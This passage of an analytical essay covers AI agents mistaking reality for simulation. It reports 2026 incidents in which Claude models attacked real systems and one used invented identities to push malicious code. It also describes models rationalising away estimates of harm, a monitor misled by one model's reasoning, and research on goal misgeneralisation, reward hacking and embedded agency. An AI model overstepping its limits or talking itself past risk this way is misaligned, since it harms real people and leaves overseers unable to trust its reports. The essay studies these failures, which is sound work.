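This gives a *q* of about 0.48. On these figures, a model that is more than about 48% sure that no time has passed will treat a correct date as evidence that it is not in the real world. Its mistake is a self-locating belief, this time about when it is. Training could easily produce this mistake, since everything a model reads in training was written before a cutoff date.

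The research model reasoned similarly, and at one point supposed that the whole test might be running in a "FUTURE-DATED, HERMETICALLY SEALED REPLICA" of the internet. In a later set of tests, Anthropic recorded a model arguing that certificates on the real internet would carry dates from 2025, because it assumed the year was 2025. The model correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, but its argument was bad.

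Unfamiliar certificate issuers raise the same problem, because a model should expect the internet to have changed since its training data ended. If it assumes that nothing has changed, clocks, certificates and file dates will all look odd to it for the same reason, so it should not count each as a separate sign that the environment is staged.

### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had come to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real.

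By September, Anthropic thought its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong, because its only evidence was the models' own statements. It now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. A reckless model tends to keep trying to solve a task even when this could do harm.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of reality, Anthropic showed each result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, after about 1% of its actions. After 72% of its actions it described the result as part of the simulation, and after the rest it did not consider whether the result was real or simulated.

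Bias explains only part of the gap between 79% and 1%. The separate copies had not read the prompt, and an ideal Bayesian that had read it would also have needed more evidence to call a result real. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, whereas the model in the run was working on a task and commented only when it chose to. But the comparison does rule out the explanation that Mythos 5 could not tell what real systems look like.

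The change in the model's answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the software, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That figure had dropped to about 15% by action 250 of 1,881, and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. Evidence that the environment was real had been accumulating throughout, so an ideal learner would have become more confident that its actions might affect real systems.

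Twice during the run, the record grew too long for the model to read at once, and a summary replaced the earlier part. The rate at which the model acknowledged real effects fell to almost zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second. The internet had not changed at either point, so the model's judgment apparently depended a good deal on how the summary described the situation.

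In one exchange, Mythos 5 said that it would not take its next step if the target were real, and it put the probability that the target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, although it had learned nothing new about the target. In 56% of the cases where the model admitted some chance of real harm, it withdrew the admission when Anthropic asked why it was continuing, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions.

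Even a 5% chance that the target was real should probably have stopped the model. Suppose finding the secret has a value of 1 and attacking a real system has a value of −100. The expected value of going ahead is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, and it is positive only when the chance that the target is real is below about 1%. With these values, an agent that wants to continue has to be almost certain that the target isn't real, which gives it a reason to dismiss its doubts.

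### Belief and action

A model's statements about whether its environment is real may have little connection with what it does. Anthropic tested this by *resampling*, which means editing the record of a run, restarting the model many times from the edited point and counting what it does next. One restart point was just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model said the internet might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. The model still acted outside the test network in about 45% of restarts, whether the added evidence pointed to reality, to a simulation or to neither.

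Moderately strong evidence could change what Mythos 5 said, but it changed its plan only after a result explicitly confirmed that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. It then never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The research model put far more effort into finding out where it was, using roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real after it lost contact with its assigned target. According to Anthropic, the evidence was mixed. The certificates were genuine, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. During the run, the model interpreted 31% of this evidence as a sign of reality and 38% as a sign of simulation. A separate copy that saw the same items one at a time interpreted 66% of them as signs of reality. When Anthropic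 replayed this period, 75% of the time the model concluded that it was in a simulation.

The model should also have considered a replica of the entire internet far less likely at the outset than a fake network of a few machines. A small network is easy to build, and the prompt gave the model good reason to expect one, whereas a replica of the internet would be far more elaborate. Each realistic detail the model found would have required a larger simulation, so it should have counted as evidence against the simulation hypothesis. If an agent keeps enlarging its imagined simulation to fit whatever it sees, no observation can contradict that hypothesis.

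The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of restarts. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company name with an invented one. When Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it stopped every time. Evidence that the company was real therefore did affect whether the model stopped, but it was partly luck that it stopped in the run Anthropic reported in July.

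A small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depend heavily on one another, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

Whether the target was real hardly affected what Opus 4.7 did. When Anthropic questioned the model, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. With the record unedited, it interacted with the real site in about 69% of restarts. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed that rate, to about 67%, but a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had given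 it permission, the model always answered that nobody had.

### Why the mistaken belief lasted

The models' prompt described the exercise as a simulation. People who design such exercises include realistic details on purpose, so a realistic target is only weak evidence that a model is on the real internet. An agent that could never trust its instructions about a test would also be of little use. The Next Web puts much of the blame on the companies that build and run such tests, but its article *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also describes Mythos 5 as defending a false premise against contrary evidence.

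Trust in the prompt explains why Mythos 5 first believed it was in a simulation, but it explains less well why the model kept believing this. An agent that starts at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation needs only seven independent observations, each twice as likely in reality as in a simulation, to conclude that reality is more likely. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, though its observations were not independent, since one good simulator could have faked many of them together. But the prompt had also stated that it had no internet access, so reaching something that looked exactly like the internet gave it grounds to doubt the prompt.

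Alternatively, the models may simply have failed to update their beliefs, as the scientific agents in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues often did when they ignored their own results. Mythos 5 ran no systematic test of whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic also found that it tended to continue whatever it was already doing. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A record full of its own remarks about a "simulated internet" could similarly have led it to keep believing that the internet was simulated, even if it had no stake in whether that was true.

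The third possibility is that the task biased the belief. The best evidence for this comes from the research model. Anthropic changed the model's instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made it impossible. The model then gave up in every restart within four turns of losing its target. When Anthropic restarted it around the time it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of restarts. In another experiment, Anthropic showed the model only unmistakable evidence that its targets were real. It never attacked them, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated.

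In the actual run, the research model had no such way out. The early Opus 4.6 had a command for abandoning its task, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up eight times before the run ended. An agent that can neither finish its task nor leave it has a motive to conclude that the next available target is part of the exercise.

Other signs of bias in Mythos 5 are weaker. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into a written description. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description included some sign that they were real. Such tools can produce false details, and Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive.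 It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

Most likely, the research model got the belief from its prompt and kept it partly because of pressure to finish the task. For Mythos 5, the influence of the task is hard to separate from that of everything the model had already written. Both influences count against the fourth premise, because training could leave a model prone to either one in any long task.

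Seven runs are too few to say how common the mistake is. They involved four models with different training, in different exercises, so Anthropic warned in July against treating them as a controlled comparison. Every prompt contained the same false assurance, so the runs cannot show how often a model would mistake the real internet for a simulation if nobody had told it that it was in one. The restarts are better controlled, but they begin from a record in which the model has already begun to go wrong.

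Mythos 5's repeated claims that nothing was real also persuaded a monitor, an AI model that reads other models' work and flags dangerous behaviour. Anthropic gave the monitor the record of the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

### A test with the internet switched on

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise and deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

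In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model often continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model frequently treated real targets as simulated. When AISI asked whether continuing would do harm, it often said yes and continued anyway.

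This is worse than what Anthropic found in its own restarts, where a plain statement that a machine was live stopped the original plan every time. The two tests differed in the task, the wording and when the model got the information, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Still, telling a model the truth may not reliably correct its belief that it is in a simulation.

Newer models seem to do better. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where they correctly said that the environment was a simulation. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that is better at recognising simulations could behave differently on the real internet.

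XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested.

An outside investigation could help settle such questions, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

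Two METR publications from the autumn of 2026 address other matters, so the detailed evidence about the four incidents still comes from the company that trained the models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written in August. METR's November report is about the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) notes that it is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

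### What training contributed

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of Mythos 5's behaviour and did not find a single cause. Much of this training was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward. In about one episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by claiming that its surroundings were simulated. In one of these episodes, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

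Most of these episodes came from a group of tasks with mock websites, and flaws in some of the tasks made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the websites were fake. The behaviour became rarer as training went on, so there is no clear sign that training consistently rewarded it.

Training can favour a model's belief that it is in a simulation without rewarding that belief directly. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulations. As in the coin factory example, the training frequencies would become the model's prior, so if 99% of its tasks were simulated, it would start at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Those odds would be correct throughout training but badly wrong once the model moved to the real world.

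A model trained almost entirely in simulations rarely encounters a real system, so training rarely penalises it for treating one as fake. If it learns that its actions harm no one when it doubts that its surroundings are real, that lesson is true of nearly everything it has experienced.

A model's tendency to keep pursuing the task seems easier to reduce. Anthropic has training environments with impossible tasks, where the model earns reward only by accepting failure. It left early versions out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the model trained without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

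In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it on more of these environments. An AI grader then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The saved copy averaged about 5.2 before the extra training and about 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, but its training also included a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the extra environments may not account for the whole difference between it and the experimental model.

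These environments reward a model for stopping, but they need not teach it to recognise the real world. The designers of the fantasy kingdom could similarly include impossible quests and reward agents for saying that they can't be completed. An agent trained this way might find it easier to admit that it had left the kingdom, because it could stop looking for the dragon whether or not the kingdom was real.

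## When the simulation teaches the agent a wrong picture of itself

The sceptic in the forum thread worried about an agent that is wrong about itself, whereas the Claude models in the 2026 incidents were wrong about their surroundings. The agent's simulated world contains no "self-spot", meaning a place where its mind resides. After the transition, it discovers that it runs on a machine in the world it observes.

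The agent's thinking happens on a computer outside the simulated kingdom, so the agent could search the whole kingdom without finding anything that produces its thoughts. If it concludes that its mind is separate from the matter around it, it is right for as long as it stays there. The conclusion becomes false when the agent moves to the real world, where the processors it runs on are physical objects that it may see through a camera.

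This differs from learning new physics. An agent that discovers that spells fail and electric motors work changes its predictions about the world around it, but it can still assume that its memory is accurate and that nothing outside can interfere with its reasoning. If it discovers that it runs on a rack of computers, it has to give up those assumptions too, because somebody may have edited its memories and a power cut could stop it thinking. It relied on its memory and reasoning in every earlier update, so the discovery affects how far it should trust the rest of what it knows.

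### An agent outside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, she is made of the same material as the rest of it, and her own choices are among the facts about it.

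Alexei is a *Cartesian agent*, one modelled as standing outside its world and connected to it only by inputs and outputs. The name comes from Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate. Emmy is an *embedded agent*, one that is part of the world it acts on.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, is Cartesian by definition. At each step it sends out an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It forecasts percepts with a weighted sum:

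probability of the percepts given the actions = sum over all environments of (weight of the environment × probability that it produces those percepts when it receives those actions)

An environment in this sense only turns actions into percepts. It doesn't specify where the actions come from, so it can't contain the computation that chooses them. An environment may include a computer that looks exactly like the one AIXI runs on, but nothing that happens to that computer can change how AIXI expects to choose. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as believing that its policy is fixed and that no event in the environment can overwrite it.

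AIXI also could not fit into its own hypothesis class, because every environment in the class is computable and AIXI is not. Limiting the computation doesn't solve this. AIXItl, a computable version, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. With *l* at 20 and *t* at 1,000, it has to run about a million programs for up to 1,000 steps each, or about a billion steps per turn. Any world that contains this agent must run for at least that many steps per turn, but the agent considers no world that runs for more than 1,000. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that such a learner gives zero probability to its own existence.

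In the terms used earlier, the learner is misspecified, so the convergence theorems no longer guarantee good forecasts. Its forecasts may still be good, because a small program can roughly describe a large machine, much as an astronomer can think about a galaxy.

### The anvil

The best-known illustration is the *anvil problem*. Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI considers dropping an anvil on the case that holds its processor. A sensible agent would foresee that this would end its experience. In *The Problem with AIXI*, an imagined dialogue with a defender of AIXI, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI would expect to keep perceiving something, probably the same laboratory. If it had noticed that its camera lens gets gritty, it might even expect a clearer view after smashing the camera.

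Two programs agree on everything AIXI has seen so far, but after the anvil falls, one continues to produce pictures of the laboratory and the other produces nothing. Since past observations fit both equally well, the odds between them depend entirely on the prior. If the rule that ends the pictures requires 20 extra bits, the odds are about a million to one that the pictures continue. More experience will not help, because an agent's record contains only moments that it survived. In the earlier example, Solomonoff's predictor could drop the theory of an everlasting kingdom as soon as spells stopped working, but AIXI will have no chance to drop the theory that it is indestructible after the anvil destroys it.

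However, the program that predicts an end to the pictures may not be the longer one. Suppose AIXI has learned a lot about its hardware. Its best program might then simulate the physics of the laboratory and read the camera's pictures from the voltage in a certain wire. When the anvil cuts the wire in this simulation, the pictures stop without any special rule about endings, and a program in which they continue would need the extra bits. In the comments, Bensinger concedes that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started with no concept of death and eventually formed one.

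Wyeth and Hutter note that the interaction between an agent and its environment may also end after a finite time. The theory represents this possibility by letting the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one. Under a common convention, AIXI receives no reward after the interaction ends, which would normally give it a good reason to avoid the anvil.

So AIXI can represent an end to its inputs or an environment that no longer responds to its actions, but it cannot represent damage to its own reasoning. A lighter blow might leave the machine running with a false memory or worse judgement. AIXI has no hypothesis for this, because its definition assumes that it will always choose the best action for the history it has recorded.

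### Teaching it to be careful

The defender in Bensinger's dialogue suggests that a human supervisor could teach AIXI to avoid danger, as pain teaches children, by lowering its reward whenever it lifted an anvil or approached a cliff. AIXI is extremely good at extending a pattern from eight dangers to a ninth.

Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous, which may not include unfamiliar threats. It would also learn that penalties come only when somebody's hand is near the button, and it might test the cliff edge when nobody was at the button. Simply avoiding cliffs doesn't suit every job either, since a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to go near them.

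The defender also suggests that the engineers start AIXI off in a simulated hell, so that it would remember a terrible time before it had a body and expect to return there if it lost the body. Bensinger objects that if the agent were too frightened to test this false belief, the fear might spread to harmless activities. If it did run tests, it might discover that people had put it in the simulated hell for a while, and that this had nothing to do with anvils. A frightened AIXI would resemble the agent with a dogmatic prior, which never tried the one action that would have corrected its beliefs.

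Another objection is that anvils are dangerous to every learner. V_V, a commenter on Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014), points out that trial and error is risky wherever some mistakes are permanent, and thinks there is no general solution without supervision or prior knowledge of the specific environment. Human children need both, and people who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they can know that they have brains. An agent with a correct picture of itself could still die because it didn't know what anvils do, so the anvil is not a reliable test of whether an agent's picture of itself is wrong.

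### A doctrine or a built-in assumption

V_V also makes an argument that strengthens the forum defender's remark about mind/matter duality. People start out as dualists by intuition, and many have revised this view in light of evidence. Even those who say they believe in a supernatural soul usually know that drugs, injuries and illnesses that affect the brain can change how a person thinks, and they act on that knowledge.

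This is good evidence that a learner can begin with dualism and get past it. But dualism in humans is one belief among others, and the human brain can also represent the idea that it is false. AIXI's dualism is an assumption built into how it forms and compares beliefs. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* writes that AIXI is "structurally unable to believe otherwise", which may not be true of humans.

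An experiment shows the difference. Suppose the agent from the kingdom holds dualism as a doctrine and gives odds of one to 10,000 that it runs on the rack in front of its camera. An engineer writes down which of twenty skills the agent will lose when she switches off a particular circuit board, seals the note and then switches off the board. If the agent runs on the rack, she will nearly always be right. If it doesn't, and it loses a skill for some other reason, she will be right about one time in twenty. Each correct prediction therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the rack. Four correct predictions multiply the odds by about 160,000, raising them to about 16 to one.

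A machine built to follow AIXI's equation would lose the same skills, but the equation doesn't represent that fact. In the usual treatment, AIXI looks back on bad actions it would not have chosen as if someone else had briefly taken control. It doesn't count those actions as evidence about how the world works, so it would never learn that its thinking depends on the rack, however often the engineer repeated her experiment.

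*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post that accompanies Bensinger's dialogue, proposes turning the assumption into a belief. A *bridge hypothesis* links an agent's experience to something in its model of the world. For example, it might link a patch of colour in the agent's vision to a tile on the floor. AIXI has one fixed rule for this link, that its percepts are the output of the environment's program. An agent with bridge hypotheses would assign probabilities to different links and revise them, so it could come to believe that a certain thought and a certain pattern of voltages are the same event. Bensinger admits that the proposal is informal and that nobody has shown mathematically that it works better.

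A smaller repair may be enough in practice. Fox's *Anvil Problem* notes an argument that AIXI might avoid the anvil if its designers redefined what it does after actions it did not choose. The repaired agent ignores the record of its past actions and works out what it would have done at each step. It can see through its cameras what its body did, so it can notice when that differs from what it would have done.

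1. Engineers interfere harmlessly with the agent's processor, and its arm moves left when it had chosen right.
2. The agent looks for the simplest rule that predicts such mismatches, and finds that they follow from what the engineers do to the processor.
3. The same rule implies that an anvil on the processor would cause a mismatch that never ends, so the agent avoids anvils.

The agent believes that its choices are free and that events near the processor can stop the world from carrying them out. It never learns that the choices themselves depend on the processor, but its false belief leads it to treat anvils nearly as it would if it knew the truth. Upgrades are a harder case. A real machine can only approximate AIXI's choices, and it might mistake its own past errors for interference and conclude that more computing power would stop the interference.

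In the comments on *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger says he expects thoroughly Cartesian designs to be harmless because they would probably never become working general intelligences, since they have no hypotheses about changes to themselves. If he is right, an AI powerful enough to be worrying would not be Cartesian, which supports the optimist. Another commenter, Adele_L, imagines a Cartesian AI that notices a large amount of computing power nearby, reprograms it and so destroys itself. But she thinks a sufficiently intelligent one would still be highly dangerous, and an agent could do a lot of damage before it made such a mistake.

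### Theories of a learner inside its world

*Naturalised induction* is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes it. Soares uses an example called the Heating Up game to show why the usual mathematics does not cover this problem. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

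In AIXI's framework, a reward depends only on the actions an agent sends out. Here, two agents could send out the same command to crack the box, but the one that computed it efficiently would get ten prizes, while the one that overheated would get none. The rewards differ because of how each agent computed its action, and no environment in AIXI's hypothesis class can depend on that.

Soares says a theory would need to specify which worlds an embedded learner should consider. Almost no program contains the learner, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain one. The theory would also need a way to score learners that can change their own sensors, and a prior that favours simple worlds. Soares considered all of these problems open in 2015, and later researchers have solved parts of them.

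The most direct approach is to have AIXI predict its own actions with the same programs that predict its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. When joint AIXI acts, it treats the action as evidence for worlds in which that action was likely. They say people usually assumed this approach would fail but had not proved it, so they investigated.

Their negative result uses an environment that simply returns each action to the agent as its next percept. They prove that for some endless sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero. On the same sequence, the probability assigned by AIXI's ordinary predictor never falls below a fixed positive number. The proof uses a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn an easily predictable part of a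 sequence when the rest is not computable. They also prove a positive result: after a standard adjustment that makes its probabilities add up to one, joint AIXI learns any environment without randomness, whatever the agent does.

Both results treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. No computer program could produce the sequence on which joint AIXI fails, and joint AIXI might never produce it either. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether the agent would behave well in reasonable environments. It is also an open question whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

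Researchers at MIRI had already found a way to put an agent like AIXI into its own hypothesis class. They used a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines that can also consult it. A machine might ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 0 or 1, and then output the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes each output equally likely. An agent with such an oracle is no more powerful than the worlds it considers, so those worlds can include the agent.

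*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines a related agent, Self-AIXI, that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) consider whole *universes*, each describing the agent and everything around it together, and predict their own actions along with their percepts.

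Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is in such an agent's hypothesis class, the agent's predictions converge to the truth, even when the future differs from the past, as it can when the agent moves from the kingdom to the real world. To show this, they apply Blackwell and Dubins's theorem to an agent inside its world. They then use reflective oracles to construct a hypothesis class that includes every computable universe and still contains the truth when several of these agents meet.

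These agents' beliefs about themselves are connected to their beliefs about others. Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate, and both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Each agent can take its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, and so has a reason to cooperate. The same connection should help with the anvil. Bensinger argues that AIXI could watch an anvil crush its twin without learning anything about itself, whereas an agent that expects similar agents to have similar fates could learn from the twin.

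These results are the best support so far for the view that an ideal learner could locate itself in the world, but they require unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of agents that use reflective oracles, and say it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat its own improvement. The convergence result also covers only what the agent will actually do and observe. It doesn't guarantee correct predictions about actions the agent never takes, such as dropping an anvil on its own processor, and the agent couldn't learn from that action by trying it because it would be destroyed.

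An agent can predict its own actions without knowing that a particular machine produces them. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel address this more directly in a theory introduced in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). Their agent can ask which programs the universe is running, and whether its own program is one of them. The question makes sense only if the agent is uncertain what its own program will output, so they replace single probabilities with ranges. In an earlier proposal, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring treated the agent as just a set of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this proposal captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes so little that it may not be useful as a theory of intelligence.

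### A network raised in the kingdom

No equation prevents a neural network from representing itself as a machine. Meulemans and colleagues point out that today's foundation models, large networks first trained to predict broad data, predict actions and percepts together. A language model's own earlier words appear in the same stream of text as everyone else's, so nothing in that stream forces the model to treat its output as coming from outside the world.

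Reinforcement learning, which would probably be a large part of an agent's training in a simbox, comes from a theory that treats an agent's policy as separate from its environment. Engineers make that assumption in their mathematics, but the agent they train need not believe it. If the agent from the kingdom is a dualist, it most likely learned dualism from its experience. Its dualism would then be a learned belief, as it is in humans, and further training on real data could remove it.

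But while the network's weights stay fixed, a learned doctrine can work much like a built-in assumption. Suppose nothing in the kingdom altered the agent's memory or slowed its thinking in any training episode. Then training never shaped how the agent responds to evidence of such events. It might still reason its way to the truth, especially if it could read our books on computers. To do so, it would have to work out what it should see if the rack were doing its thinking, and the models that Gogleva and colleagues tested had trouble with that step even in a problem with only 20 invented genes.

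Training in the kingdom would also give the agent a sense of danger that AIXI lacks. AIXI has one life, so it can't learn from dying. A network's weights survive the deaths of thousands of characters, and training can use each death to make the next character more careful, much as evolution gave animals pain and fear. The agent would arrive in our world afraid of swords and cliffs. If engineers gave it a robot body and kept its processors in another building, it might defend the robot but ignore an impending power cut to its processors.

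The designers could correct part of this picture without telling the agents anything about computers. For example, wine in the kingdom could add noise to a drinker's network, and a blow to the head could erase some of the victim's memories. To do well, agents would have to learn that objects in the world can change how they think, and some might conclude that the mind is in the head. That would be false in the kingdom, where the head is only an image. But an agent that believed it could more easily form the right kind of hypothesis after the transition, because it would only have to look for its mind in a different object.

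## Whether good conduct survives a correct change of belief

Suppose that within a week the agent from the kingdom works out that its old world ran on a computer, that its thoughts run on processors in the next building, and that the people on its cameras are real. The defender of simulation would be right that the agent would update its beliefs. But this would not settle the sceptic's question of whether anything would go wrong, because an agent with accurate beliefs can still do a great deal of harm.

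### Beliefs change and goals stay

In decision theory, an agent gives each possible outcome of an action a probability and a value, and picks the action with the highest total:

expected value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)

Bayes' rule uses evidence to update an agent's probabilities, but it has no term for the agent's values. An ideal learner can therefore revise everything it believes about the world and still want what it wanted before.

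Training in a simulation can leave the designers with a wrong idea of what an agent wants. Suppose simulated villagers who need help always ring the temple bell, and stop ringing it when help arrives. The designers reward agents for helping. An agent that wants to help people and an agent that wants bells to stop ringing would do the same things and earn the same reward. In the real world, the second agent would learn what fire alarms are, how they work and why people install them, and then cut their wires to stop the ringing.

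This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the classic demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

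To distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behaviour in the new levels. Either the agent is pursuing some goal, or it is following a rule that isn't aimed at anything. They classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation when the agent earns little reward and its behaviour is more probable under the first explanation.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which of them mattered.

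The CoinRun agent had no memory of earlier moments and may never have learned to recognise a coin. The experiment therefore doesn't show an agent that corrects its beliefs but keeps acting as before. A newer experiment with language models comes closer to showing this.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems converted to multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn rewards by solving the problems or by always choosing A. Either way, every rewarded answer was correct. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions.

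Llama 3.1-8B chose option A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, compared with 82% for a copy trained on shuffled answers. Some models still solved the problems in their reasoning. In about 66% of all test problems, an AI judge found that Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model then selected a wrong option, usually A. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number at the end of the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. By either measure, the model often worked out the correct answer but still did what training had rewarded.

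Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family mostly resisted the shortcut, but Llama 3.1-8B did not, so size alone doesn't protect a model. Further training on shuffled answers removed the habit in some models, but two of the three trained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time on general-knowledge questions afterwards. Mishra and colleagues also gave this model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. Before the further training, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. They used only one question of this kind, but the result shows how a habit with no moral content can produce harmful choices in a new setting.

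### When the update triggers the bad behaviour

In these experiments, a correct belief fails to improve conduct, but it can also make conduct worse. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate two characters. Alice answers a question correctly if it is labeled A and refuses if it is labeled B, while Bob does the opposite. The trained model imitated each character about half the time.

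The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. After this training, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on identical questions labelled B.

If A is the simulation and B is the real world, Alice behaves well until it correctly concludes that it has left the simulation. It would stay helpful if it missed the transition.

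A simple mathematical model explains why training doesn't remove such a character. Each character has a score, and a higher score gives it a larger share of the model's answers. During training,

rate of change of a character's score = its share × (its average reward in training − the average reward of the whole mixture)

The formula doesn't include behaviour outside training. Suppose two characters tie for the highest reward in the kingdom, but one of them would turn against people in the real world. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that whichever of the two starts with the larger share will increase its lead over the other, as long as training also includes a character that earns less reward.

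In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's work on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Training on the 2026 tasks then didn't improve its work on the 2027 tasks. Developers could retrain an agent like this every year in the real world and still find that it underperforms on the next year's tasks.

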